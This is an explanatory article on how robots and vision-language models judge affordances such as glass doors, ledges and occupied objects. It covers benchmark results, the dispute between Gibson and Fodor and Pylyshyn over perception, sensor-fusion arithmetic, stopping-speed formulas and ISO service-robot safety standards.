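Some scores are too low to be believable measures of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0% on colour in the ordinary photographs and 50.2% on colour in the humanoid's photographs. Colour was multiple choice, so random guessing should have scored above zero. Perhaps the model refused to answer, or the scoring software could not read its answers. The averages include such scores, so they probably understate some models' ability.

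### Objects that are occupied or dirty

You can normally heat food in a microwave, but not while someone else's meal is in it. Several of A4Bench's questions are about affordances that change like this, such as concrete that people can walk on once it has set. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a simulated household robot can deal with such changes. Its benchmark, DynAfford, gives the robot an instruction such as "put cloth into the drawer". In some tasks everything is ready to use, but in others the cloth is dirty, the microwave is occupied or a pan has already been used, and the instruction doesn't mention it. The robot has to notice the problem and then wait or clean the object.

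ADAPT is their remedy, an extra module that works with an existing planner in two steps:

1. Before the robot uses an object that might be unavailable, a vision-language model compares the current view with one picture of a similar object that is ready and one of an object that is not.
2. If the object isn't ready, a language model chooses what to do first. The robot then returns to its original plan.

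The table shows how often the robot completed its task in rooms that were not in the training data. CAPEAM (2023) and FILM (2021) are planners. ADAPT normally uses a small vision-language model that the researchers trained for the first step, but one row shows its results with GPT-4o instead.

| Planner | Objects ready (502 tasks) | Objects not ready (493 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| CAPEAM | 37.1% | 1.4% |
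| CAPEAM with ADAPT | 38.2% | 3.7% |
| CAPEAM with ADAPT using GPT-4o | 37.3% | 1.4% |
| FILM | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| FILM with ADAPT | 21.5% | 10.8% |

CAPEAM completed seven of the 493 tasks in which an object wasn't ready. The two sets contain different mixes of objects, and an unready object adds steps to a task, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

In one task, the robot had to heat an egg, but the microwave was occupied. CAPEAM tried to open it, then turned right and left until the episode ended after 797 steps, even though the microwave had become free. With ADAPT, CAPEAM waited, opened the microwave and finished in 206 steps. The failed run resembles the episode in which Claude Opus 5.5 pressed a simulated robot against a closed glass door for 150 steps. In both cases, the software kept going without identifying why an action had failed.

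Chen and colleagues also tested a hand-written rule that used the true state of every object. CAPEAM succeeded in 6.2% of tasks alone, 27.7% with ADAPT and 46.2% with the rule, and all the scores in this comparison were higher than in the table. They conclude that the main difficulty is judging an object's state from images. That explains the 18.5-point gap between ADAPT and the rule, but the robot still failed more than half the tasks when it had perfect information, so better planning and control would also help.

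These results come from old planners in simulated kitchens and bathrooms, and a current model might do much better. Chen and colleagues also warn that the simulation leaves out physical uncertainty and safety constraints. A real robot that opened a microwave at the wrong moment could spill hot soup, while the simulated one only lost time.

### The mug of milk

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Meets the Eye*, tested more recent models on 904 real photographs that are easy to misread. In one, a mug full of milk looks upside down because the white surface of the milk resembles the bottom of the mug. When the researchers asked models to plan how to put a straw in the mug, some models' plans began with turning it over, which would spill the milk. The mug has a hidden affordance, since a straw would go straight in.

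The test, MSIBench, has 1,808 true-or-false questions, 1,808 open questions and 107 tasks that require the model to plan a series of actions. The table shows the results for three commercial models at their standard settings and the average for all ten commercial configurations.

| | True or false | Open questions | Action planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 85.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.3% | 69.6% | 39.3% |
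| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 50.5% | 43.9% |
| Average of ten commercial configurations | 62.6% | 61.6% | 44.7% |

GPT-5.5 did hardly better than chance on the true-or-false questions, where guessing would get 50% right. It improved when told to inspect the picture, then work out how the objects relate, and only then infer the physical situation. Its score on open questions rose by 20.7 points and its planning score from 43.9% to 54.2%. Claude Opus 4.7's planning score rose from 39.3% to 52.3%. The standard scores therefore depend on the instructions as well as the models' abilities. A company using such a model in a robot could write better instructions, but nearly half the plans would still fail.

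Longer reasoning helped less reliably. It raised GPT-5.5's planning score to 57.0% at the highest setting but lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 63.6% to 57.9%. There were only 107 planning tasks, so Gemini's drop could be due to chance.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead also calls for some caution, because another Gemini model drafted the questions and judged the open answers and plans, and it might have favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash. However, people checked and revised all the drafts. Bias in the judging can't fully explain the lead either, since Gemini 3.5 Flash also led on the true-or-false questions, which needed no judge.

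Yang and colleagues don't compare the models with people, who might also find these pictures hard. Many of the photographs come from websites such as Reddit, where people share pictures that fooled them. A4Bench's questions were selected because a model got them wrong, and these photographs were selected largely because they confuse people, so neither test's score shows how often a model would make mistakes in an ordinary kitchen.

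### Common results and missing cases

In PAC Bench, DynAfford and MSIBench, models did worse when they had to judge whether an action would work than when they had to describe an object or use one that was ready. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 70% of MSIBench's open questions correctly but made a workable plan in only 39% of the planning tasks. Those tasks use a small subset of the pictures and may be harder in other ways, so the difference between the scores is only a rough measure. Still, engineers should not assume that a robot will act correctly just because its model can describe the scene.

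The A4Bench results fit this pattern less well. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 14.8% on the questions about shape, size and material and 8.5% on the time-dependent, cultural and individual questions combined. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 14.9% and 14.3%, so context made almost no difference.

Training on closely related material helped in both studies that tried it. ADAPT's small trained model led to more completed tasks than GPT-4o did. Further training on spatial and planning exercises that did not ask about illusions raised the average scores of five small models on MSIBench by 15 points. The researchers tested on different images from those used in training, but 600 of the 1,000 training images came from MSIBench's own collection. Neither study shows that the gains would carry over to a building unlike the ones in its data.

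None of the four tests reports a separate score for glass barriers, so the glass-detection trials described earlier are better evidence of whether a robot would hit a pane. The tests barely cover differences between users' bodies, apart from A4Bench's 203 individual questions, and CapNav measures those differences more directly. None of the four tests put a model in control of a physical robot.

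## Can appearance alone settle what a surface allows?

Scores on tests like these will probably keep rising as models improve. But a short argument suggests that training can't remove every error from a system that judges a surface only by how it looks:

1. What a surface affords depends on its material, the actor's body and sometimes a community's practice.
2. Two situations can differ in one of these, so that an action is possible in one but not in the other, and still give a sensor the same input.
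3. A fixed mapping from input to judgement, such as a trained network whose weights no longer change, gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input.
4. The mapping is therefore wrong in at least one of the two situations, however much data went into its training.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the input leaves more than one answer open. Each of Gibson's three cases provides an example:

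- **Glass and air:** A robot's camera faces a corridor through an open doorway, then through a clean glass door whose frame is out of view. The robot can drive through only the doorway.
- **One ledge and two users:** A camera photographs the 45-centimetre ledge from the earlier example twice. The first time an adult behind the camera wants to step onto it, and the second time a young child does. The photographs are the same, but only the adult can step up.
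- **One object in two communities:** A postal worker empties a postbox every day. In another country, someone has put an identical box beside a road as an ornament. Close-up photographs of the two boxes look alike, but only letters posted in the first one arrive.

If a model answers "yes" both times, it reports a false affordance in one situation. If it answers "no" both times, it misses a real one in the other. It could answer "unsure", but the robot still has to do something, and if the robot stops at every such opening, it will stop at the open doorway too.

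### How much a sensor limits a robot

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) quantify this kind of limit in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*. They prove an upper bound on a robot's performance that holds for any control method, regardless of its design or computing power. They were motivated partly by the question of whether a self-driving car with only cameras, the approach Tesla favours, can ever match the collision rate of a car with more kinds of sensor, like Waymo's. The paper doesn't settle this, but it gives a method for tackling such questions.

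For a single decision scored between 0 and 1, the bound depends on two quantities. One is q, the best average score the robot could get with no sensor at all, by always taking the same action. The other is I, the amount of information, in bits, that the sensor reading carries about the situation. The robot's average score can't be higher than the largest p for which

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

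Suppose half the openings in a building are clear and half contain glass, and the robot scores 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. Without a sensor it would be right half the time, so q is 1/2. If clear and glazed openings produce identical images, I is 0 and no network can do better than 50%. If the images differ slightly and carry a tenth of a bit of information about which openings contain glass, the limit is about 68%, and with a full bit it is 100%. More training data may help a network get closer to the limit, but it can't help the network exceed it.

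The limit also depends on the task. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a drone flying past obstacles that are always arranged so that the same sequence of movements avoids them. That drone can do well with a very poor depth sensor. If the gaps are in a different place each time, the same sensor may limit how well it flies.

### Inputs that are almost the same

One objection is that two real scenes hardly ever produce identical inputs. Glass usually has a frame, some dirt or a reflection, and the detectors described earlier use these cues to find it.

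The trace that remains depends on the lighting. Suppose a robot in a dim corridor faces a glass door onto a sunlit street 50 times as bright. The pane reflects about 8% of the corridor's light, which is 0.16% of the brightness of the street. On a camera that records brightness in 256 equal steps, the reflection adds less than half a step, and noise would normally hide it. At night, if the corridor is 50 times as bright as the street, the reflection is more than four times as bright as the view outside, so the pane would be hard to miss in the same camera's image.

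The objection is therefore right about many panes but not all of them. The two inputs also don't have to match exactly, because even a small overlap between them puts the limit below 100%. Image datasets are a poor way to measure how often a robot meets a pane with no usable trace, because if people label glass by looking at photographs, they will miss those panes.

The objection doesn't apply to the ledge. The two photographs match because neither shows the user, so a better picture of the ledge wouldn't help.

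### When a good guess is enough

A robot may not need to be certain that an opening is clear. If nearly every opening that looks clear is clear, going ahead is usually right. Fodor and Pylyshyn make a similar point about people in *How direct is visual perception?* (1981). They argue that the light reaching the eye often fits more than one scene, but perception is still accurate as long as the assumptions behind it hold most of the time.

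Good guesses reduce harm, but only down to a certain level. In the earlier example of 1,000 openings, even the cautious robot made needless stops and could still occasionally collide. Further training can't remove these errors if nothing in the robot's input distinguishes one doubtful opening from another. An ultrasonic sensor might remove some of them by showing which doubtful openings contain glass.

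The best guess also depends on where the robot is. Suppose glass blocks one in 1,000 clear-looking openings in the homes where a company collected its training data, but one in 20 in an office block. The robot should then go ahead in the homes and stop in the office block, even if the images are the same. If it was trained only in the homes, it would hit glass at about one in 20 of the office openings. *An ecological approach to disjunctivism* (2021), a philosophy paper that builds on Gibson, argues similarly that a skill at telling things apart can be exercised only in its proper environment.

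### Adding information, and comparing robots with people

Another objection is that engineers can give the system more information. It can use a capability profile to distinguish the adult from the child, and its location to determine which country's customs apply. Both can help, but a system that uses them is no longer judging by appearance alone, so they don't refute the argument.

Some pairs remain indistinguishable even with the added information. Two wheelchair users may have the same profile but differ in arm strength, which the profile leaves out. A location shows which country a postbox is in, but not whether anyone still empties it. Moving the camera provides more images, but in the model used by Karim and colleagues, a window and an open doorway also produce the same motion.

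Memory also adds information beyond appearance. A robot that hit a pane yesterday can avoid the spot today because the collision is now part of its input. The bound that Majumdar and colleagues prove already allows for this, since it covers methods that use every reading the robot has taken so far. Choosing answers at random doesn't solve the problem either, because the robot would sometimes be right about each of two situations that look the same, but never reliably right about both.

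Roboticists call situations that produce the same observation "aliased". Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues (2023), in *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics*, give the example of shopping mall corridors that look alike. They describe a planning method that scores an action on the uncertainty it removes as well as its progress towards the goal. An agent looking for the best apple shop in town would then have a reason to ask for the address, although asking doesn't produce an apple. A robot at a doorway could touch the surface for the same reason, as the next section explains.

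People also make these mistakes, for example when they walk into glass. The argument applies to anyone or anything that relies on the same input, including a person judging by eye and a program with hand-written rules, so it is no reason to prefer either to a trained network.

Pedestrians vary in height, attention and experience, so one may notice a pane that another walks into. Robots with the same sensors and software will all tend to fail at the same pane in the same light. Waymo, for example, recalled thousands of cars after one ended up in a creek. But a software update can also correct the whole fleet at once.

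### Absent information and unused information

Before trying to fix an error, an engineer should find out whether the input lacked the necessary information or the software failed to use it. The information is absent if no method could distinguish the two situations using that input, and unused if some method could but the system doesn't.

Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a bird that flies into a window. A person might recognise the window from the same pattern of light, because people know much more about windows than birds do. In that case, the information was present but the bird couldn't use it. A person can still walk into a spotless pane with no visible frame, because knowing about windows doesn't help if nothing in the light distinguishes the pane from air.

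If another method gets the right answer from the same input, the input contains the necessary information. Foster and colleagues changed one rule in the mapping software and recovered, from their recording of the glass atrium, most of the glass that an ordinary map had erased. In the CapNav tests, models likewise did not use door widths and other dimensions that they needed to compare with the user's profile.

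Showing that information is absent from the input is harder. One network's failure proves little, since a better network might succeed. The most convincing evidence is a pair of different situations that produce the same input, like the mirror and screen scenes that Karim and colleagues generated.

Training helps only when the input contains information that the system isn't yet using. A network can learn that a metal frame with a handle often holds glass, because the frame and handle are visible in the image. But more photographs of ledges won't show the size of whoever is behind the camera. Conversely, a company might buy an unnecessary radar to find glass when its lidar already detects the glass and its mapping software deletes it.

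Some failures involve both problems. In *HumanCLAW*, the simulated body that sat down in empty air had no sense of touch, so tactile information was missing. But the model could have estimated where the seat was from its record of recent steps. A touch signal would probably help even if the record contained enough information, because feeling the edge of a sofa is easier than calculating its position.

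### The dispute over whether light specifies affordances

Gibson claimed that the light reaching the eye specifies affordances, so he would have rejected the idea that appearance generally leaves them open. Roughly, he meant that in an animal's normal surroundings, a particular pattern of light occurs only when a particular affordance is present. He looked for these patterns in invariants, his term for features of the light that stay the same while the viewer moves. One example is the ratio of a doorway's width to eye height, from the earlier calculation. Gibson argued that a combination of invariants is itself an invariant, so a person can perceive that a ledge is a seat without first working out its height, flatness and rigidity.

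Warren defends this view today. Vision textbooks usually begin by saying that the available information is not enough to determine what people perceive. Warren replies that if this were so, it is hard to see how vision could have got started.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn thought that Gibson's theory risked explaining nothing. If perceiving a shoe just means picking up the property of being a shoe, the same explanation works for anything a person can recognise. They argued that the eye responds only to properties of light. A hologram reproduces the light from an object without the object, and people see the object anyway. If someone turns off the lamp, the object is still there but nobody sees it. They concluded that a person has to infer the object from the light, using knowledge of how the two usually go together.

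They also argued that a stimulus often has more than one possible cause. In one experiment, listeners played a recording of "determine" with a cough in place of the "t" heard the whole word, with a cough in the background. The same cough can stand in for the "k" sound in "escape", so the cough alone doesn't determine which sound people hear.

Gibson usually answered such results by saying that people can gather more information, for example by walking around a room that looks normal only from one peephole. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a theory still has to explain what people perceived before they moved. This matters a great deal for a robot, which may hit the glass before it has gathered more information.

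Four of Gibson's followers, Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace, published a reply the same year. They argued that perception can't be based on inference, because an animal would need the right concepts and hypotheses before it could infer anything, and inference can't explain where those came from. This objection is weaker against robots, whose designers and training data supply the concepts and hypotheses. Turvey and his colleagues held that natural laws link affordances to patterns of light, sound or electricity within an animal's own environment, so an animal that detects the pattern perceives the affordance without inference.

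A shark finds a flatfish buried in sand by detecting the electric field around the fish. When a researcher buried electrodes that produced a similar field, sharks dug for them just as eagerly. Turvey and the others denied that the sharks had made an error, because in a shark's normal surroundings that field means food and ignoring it would have been a mistake. They used "perceive" only for cases in which the affordance is really there, so by definition perception could never be wrong. Favela and Anthony Chemero have since defended direct perception along related lines, arguing that the supposed problem of illusion disappears once perception and action are considered together.

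But the shark example also supports the underdetermination argument, since a fish and a pair of electrodes produced much the same signal and only the fish was edible. The shark gets no food from the electrodes, whether or not we call its response an error. The reply's restriction to an animal's normal surroundings is more useful to an engineer. A cue may be reliable in one environment and not in another, and a company can keep its robots where the cue works. Coco's rule against entering bus shelters is an example.

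The postbox is a harder case for Gibson's side. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that no law connects most affordances to light. Edible things, for instance, have no pattern of light in common. A working postbox and an identical ornament reflect light in the same way, so no law could link that light to posting. By Turvey and his colleagues' own definition, a person looking at the box would then be judging or inferring that it accepts letters, not perceiving it. Gibson, however, counted posting among the affordances that people perceive.

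The three sides would describe the person who walks into a glass door as follows:

- Gibson wrote that the light specified air, and that it specified the coming collision insufficiently or not at all. The person picked up misinformation.
- Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the person detected an expanding frame with a room beyond it, and inferred an open doorway. That inference is usually sound, but this time it failed.
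- Turvey and the others didn't discuss a glass door, but by their reasoning about the shark, the door looked just as a clean pane should look. The person did not perceive an opening, because there was none, and walking forward was a reasonable response to the light.

None of these accounts gives a camera-only robot a way to distinguish that door from an open one.

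## Checking a surface before relying on it

A robot in front of such a door needs information that its camera image doesn't contain. How it can get that information depends on what is missing.

| What the image lacks | How the robot can find out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether glass fills an opening | Another kind of sensor, a better angle, a light touch or a stored map | Hardware, time, map upkeep |
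| Whether a surface will bear the robot | A test load | Time, and the risk that the surface gives way |
| What the user's body can do | A measurement, a question, or letting the user reach first | The user's time and patience |
| What a community does or permits | A resident's answer, or a map of local rules | Somebody has to keep the rules up to date |

### A second sensor or a better angle

Ultrasound and radar detect glass but give only a rough direction. Researchers have also tried polarization and thermal cameras. A polarization camera measures the direction in which light waves vibrate, which helps because light reflected off glass at a slant vibrates mostly in one direction. A thermal camera records long-wave infrared, which ordinary glass blocks, so a window appears opaque in the image. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) says that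 such sensors make detection more robust, but that they add cost and complexity and are often too slow or too coarse for a moving robot. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* that polarization cameras are also very sensitive to ambient light.

With two sensors, the software needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose a camera misses 10% of panes and raises a false alarm at 2% of open doorways. An ultrasonic sensor misses 5% of panes and raises a false alarm at 5% of doorways, because its wide beam catches the frames. The robot approaches 1,000 openings, 50 of them glazed, and the two sensors' errors are independent. If a collision is again 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the average results are as follows:

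| Rule | Collisions | Needless stops | Harm, in needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 5 | 19 | 519 |
| Stop if either sensor reports glass | 0.25 | 66 | 91 |
| Stop only if both report glass | 7.25 | 1 | 726 |

Requiring both sensors to agree is worse than having only one. The gain from the "either" rule depends on the sensors making independent errors, so a second lidar would help much less than an ultrasonic sensor.

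A robot with only a lidar can sometimes get the missing information by moving. *Glass Recognition and Map Optimization Method for Mobile Robot* (2023) describes a lidar method that works only if the robot follows a set path and scans the suspected glass from directly in front. In the earlier example, the robot approaches a pane at 30° to the perpendicular. With its lidar one metre from the glass, it would have to move 58 centimetres to the side for the beam to meet the point of impact at a right angle. This move takes a few seconds, and the robot must first suspect that glass is there. Moving may not help a camera at all, as noted earlier.

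### A light touch

Chen and colleagues built a drone that suspects glass by sight and confirms it by touch. Two flexible strips stick out at the front, each weighing 3.3 grams. When a strip bends, its electrical resistance changes. The system works as follows:

1. A neural network marks possible glass in the colour image.
2. The depth camera can't measure the pane reliably but usually can measure its frame, so the software fits a flat surface to the edges and treats the area inside as a possible pane.
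3. The drone lines up with the centre of that area and flies slowly towards a point slightly beyond it.
4. If a strip bends, the software adds the whole pane to the map and plans a way round. If the drone reaches the far point without contact, the software discards the suspected pane.

Chen and colleagues' new system needs to touch each glass pane only once. An earlier design they describe had to collide repeatedly with a room's glass walls to estimate its size. They tested the new system in simulation and on flights in three real settings, and report that it navigated safely.

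Checking by touch lets the designers use a very sensitive detector, because a false alarm delays the drone by a few seconds instead of blocking its route. But the drone touches only what the detector has marked as possible glass in the camera image. If a pane has no visible frame, dirt or reflection, the detector has nothing to mark, and the drone may fly into it at full speed. The software also has to give touch priority over sight, which the babies didn't do when they patted the solid glass and still wouldn't cross it.

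### Test loads and conventions

Touch can show that a surface is there more easily than it can show that the surface will hold. The grating described earlier bends under anything heavier than 60 kilograms. If a 90-kilogram robot rolls its front wheels on first, they put about 45 kilograms on the grating, and it holds. When the back wheels follow, the load doubles and the grating bends. The robot would discover the problem only once its full weight was on the grating. A partial load can still rule out much weaker surfaces, such as a sheet of cardboard over a hole, as long as the robot can back away.

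A robot cannot detect a convention by pressing on a surface. A shoe-free floor feels like any other floor, and the slot of a disused postbox moves like that of a working one. The difference lies in what people do, so the robot has to find that out. It could post a letter to its own address and wait, but that would test the postal service rather than the box, and it would take at least a day. At a red light, a physical test is both uninformative and dangerous, because the road would support the robot but a vehicle could hit it.

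A resident can answer such questions at once, and so can a user whose body the robot doesn't know. The wording matters for the user, because people overestimate their reach when asked to judge it. If the robot says, "Please hold out your hand where you'd like the mug," the user shows a comfortable position instead of estimating one, and the robot's depth camera can measure where the hand is. The demonstration also reflects a stiff elbow or a weak shoulder that the capability profile leaves out.

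### Contact the robot did not plan

When Claude Opus 5.5 kept pressing a simulated robot against closed glass, its input did not show that the robot had stopped moving. A real robot can detect that it is blocked from a bumper switch, a rise in motor current, or wheels that turn while the camera image stays the same. A simple rule could then make the robot stop and back away after, say, two forward commands without movement.

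The map also has to keep the result, so contact readings must outweigh any number of readings from a sensor that can't detect the surface. Otherwise, later lidar readings will erase the pane from the map, and the planner will send the robot back into the glass.

Contact is a poor first line of defence, though. Whether it does damage depends mostly on how fast the robot is going.

### How fast is too fast?

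Suppose a robot detects a pane only when the pane is a distance d ahead of its front edge. During its reaction time t, it keeps moving at speed v and covers vt. It then brakes at a constant deceleration a, which takes a further v²/(2a). To stop in time, it needs

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for the highest safe speed gives

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

If d is 0.5 metres, t is 0.2 seconds and a is 1 metre per second squared, which is fairly gentle braking, the highest safe speed is √1.04 − 0.2, or about 0.82 metres per second. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second would need 0.7 metres to stop, so it would hit the glass at about 0.63 metres per second, with 40% of its original kinetic energy.

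The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 m/s |
| The sensor sits 20 cm behind the front edge, so d is 0.3 m | 0.60 m/s |
| The robot carries soup and brakes half as hard | 0.61 m/s |
| The reaction time is 0.5 s | 0.62 m/s |
| The reaction time is 15 s | 0.03 m/s |

The last row is roughly how long Gemini 2.5 Pro took per CapNav answer without long reasoning. If a robot waited that long to learn whether it could pass through an opening half a metre away, it would have to move at three centimetres per second to avoid getting there before the answer. The robot therefore needs a faster system to decide when to brake, though a large model can help plan the route.

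The formula also gives a speed limit for a robot that detects glass by touch. If a flexible probe can bend by 10 centimetres before the robot's body reaches the glass, d is 0.1 and the highest safe speed is about 0.29 metres per second. By the same formula, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has to detect the pane at least 1.4 metres ahead.

### When to stop, check or ask

The earlier cost rule offered only two choices, going and stopping. Checking is a third. Suppose a needless stop costs 1, a collision costs 100, and a reliable check, whether a touch or a question, costs c. With a probability p that a barrier is there, going costs 100p on average and stopping costs 1 − p. Checking is the cheapest choice when

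c/100 < p < 1 − c

If c is 0.2, the robot should go ahead when the chance of a barrier is below 0.2%, check when it is between 0.2% and 80%, and stop when it is higher. In the earlier example of 1,000 openings, it would drive through the 800 with a 0.1% chance of a barrier and check the 200 with a 5% chance. The total loss would be about 120, with 40 from the checks and 80 from the remaining collisions, compared with 270 for the robot that stopped at every doubtful opening.

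But 200 checks means checking one in every five openings. A touch takes the same effort every time, whereas a person who has answered the same question 40 times may start saying yes without looking. Once the penalty for a check exceeds 0.95, this robot does better to stop.

The rule needs a sound estimate of p, and a neural network's stated confidence often isn't one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, corrects for this by using the model's past record. Suppose a robot has to decide where a household wants its cups:

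1. An engineer collects 99 similar requests with known answers and notes the probability the model gave to the right answer each time.
2. The engineer sorts these from highest to lowest. The 90th is, for example, 0.15.
3. For a new request, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives at least 0.15. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

If the model gives three places probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and only the first two pass the cut-off, the robot asks which is right. The options that pass will include the right one at least 90% of the time on average. If the model often gives high probabilities to wrong options, the cut-off is lower, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. However, the guarantee holds only if new requests resemble those used to set the cut-off, so a cut-off set in one country's homes may not work in another's.

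In Amasiatu and Ameen's trials on the Pioneer robot, the two most cautious trigger points detected every pane and caused no needless stops. But the robot made only ten runs without glass, so the true false-stop rate could still be about one in four.

In the TOPGN trials, by contrast, false alarms were the main reason why the robots guided by image networks rarely reached their goals.

### Stored maps and marks on the glass

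Many companies avoid the problem by marking off the glass in advance. *Glass Recognition and Map Optimization Method for Mobile Robot* lists physical fences, magnetic strips and "virtual walls", which are lines drawn on the robot's map. It calls these measures "reliable but not flexible" and notes that virtual walls have gradually become standard on service robots. Virtual walls also work for cultural conventions. A line across the hallway keeps a robot off a shoe-free floor, even if its software contains no information about the convention.

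However, the map can become wrong. A line across a sliding glass door still blocks the robot when the door is open, and a new partition has no line until somebody draws one.

Software can do some of this work. The same paper's method finds glass in colour images, fills in the missing depth and corrects the map after the robot has recorded the building. With the corrected map, a route planner wrongly included 60% less area in one test scene and 56% less in another. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined camera images with lidar in nine building-scale scenes, over more than two kilometres of driving. Before adding a pane to the map, its software checks the pane's estimated angle against the lines in the image. The best version, with a panoramic camera, mapped 85% of the glass.

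Guo and colleagues also count free space wrongly marked as glass, because a map that blocked every doorway would cover all the glass but be useless. 15% of the glass was missing from their map, so a robot using it would still need to detect glass or move slowly near it.

Building owners can help by marking the glass. In England, the 2013 edition of Approved Document K, government guidance on part of the building regulations, recommends marking large areas of glass in buildings other than homes at two heights: 85 to 100 centimetres and 140 to 160 centimetres above the floor. The heights suit standing adults and people in wheelchairs, and the marks should contrast with the background.

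The marks suit robots less well. A lidar that scans at 50 centimetres, like the middle of the TOPGN robot's range, passes underneath both sets of marks. A depth camera may measure them correctly, but the map then shows what looks like a bar 85 centimetres above the floor. If an engineer has set the software to ignore anything higher than a 60-centimetre robot, the robot will try to drive under the bar and hit the glass. A colour camera has the best chance, as the Chicago robot that steered around a printed panel suggests. These are inferences from geometry and one video, so an owner should test the robot on the actual doors. A strip of matt film at the height of the lidar would probably help more than another row of dots at eye level.

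### What the safety standards ask

ISO 13482, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers household and service robots. The first edition is *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). In June 2026, ISO still listed the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, as a final draft awaiting approval. The certification company Intertek already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the new edition may have come out since.

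Under the 2014 edition, manufacturers should reduce risks first by making the design itself safe, then by adding protective measures, and only then by relying on instructions to the user. This is because safeguards can fail and people may not follow instructions. For glass, this order favours a low top speed, which limits the damage even when every sensor misses the pane. The standard also includes several of the measures above, such as bumpers that trigger a stop, markers on floors and walls, and limits stored in the robot's map.

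The standard defines a dangerous obstacle as any object, obstacle or ground condition that can cause harm if the robot touches or hits it. A glass door fits, but the definition doesn't mention transparency, and neither do the headings of the 2014 edition or the 2024 draft of its successor. The draft has separate clauses on sensing objects and sensing the travel surface, and it adds requirements for robots that use lifts, although the four-legged robot in CapNav could not use them. The draft excludes flying robots and sets no requirements for robots in road traffic, so it would not cover the drone that touches glass or a delivery robot's behaviour at a red light.

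*A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, from the UK's national standards body, BSI, summarises one requirement as the ability to stop safely "when an obstacle is sensed". A robot could meet that requirement and still drive through a glass pane it never sensed. The standard also tells manufacturers to consider wrong autonomous decisions, and a careful manufacturer would include mistakes about glass. ISO (2020) published test methods for stopping distances and for identifying objects, but warned that few people had tried them and too few laboratories could run them.

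The 2014 edition is more explicit about users' bodies. It requires manufacturers to consider users' different physical conditions and, for robots that carry people or assist their movements, how much human anatomy varies. For a robot that only hands someone a mug, just the first, more general requirement applies. The 2014 edition left detailed figures for children, older people and pregnant women to a later edition, and the 2024 draft still warns that some of the measurements it relies on may not suit children or older people.

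ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. The specification may leave something out, or a component may not perform well enough in some situation. BSI explains that a separate standard, ISO 26262, covers failures of the system itself. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is the first and current one, and a revision was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

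ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when a system works as intended, such as a lidar beam passing through clean glass. The flooded lane in San Antonio may be another example, if the software lacked a rule for stopping on fast roads. The standard classifies hazards by cause, so it can cover glass without naming it, but it applies only to road vehicles. A manufacturer of indoor robots could still use the method by listing the situations in which each working sensor gives a wrong answer, then testing the robot in them. A glass door at noon, with its frame out of view, would be near the top of the list.
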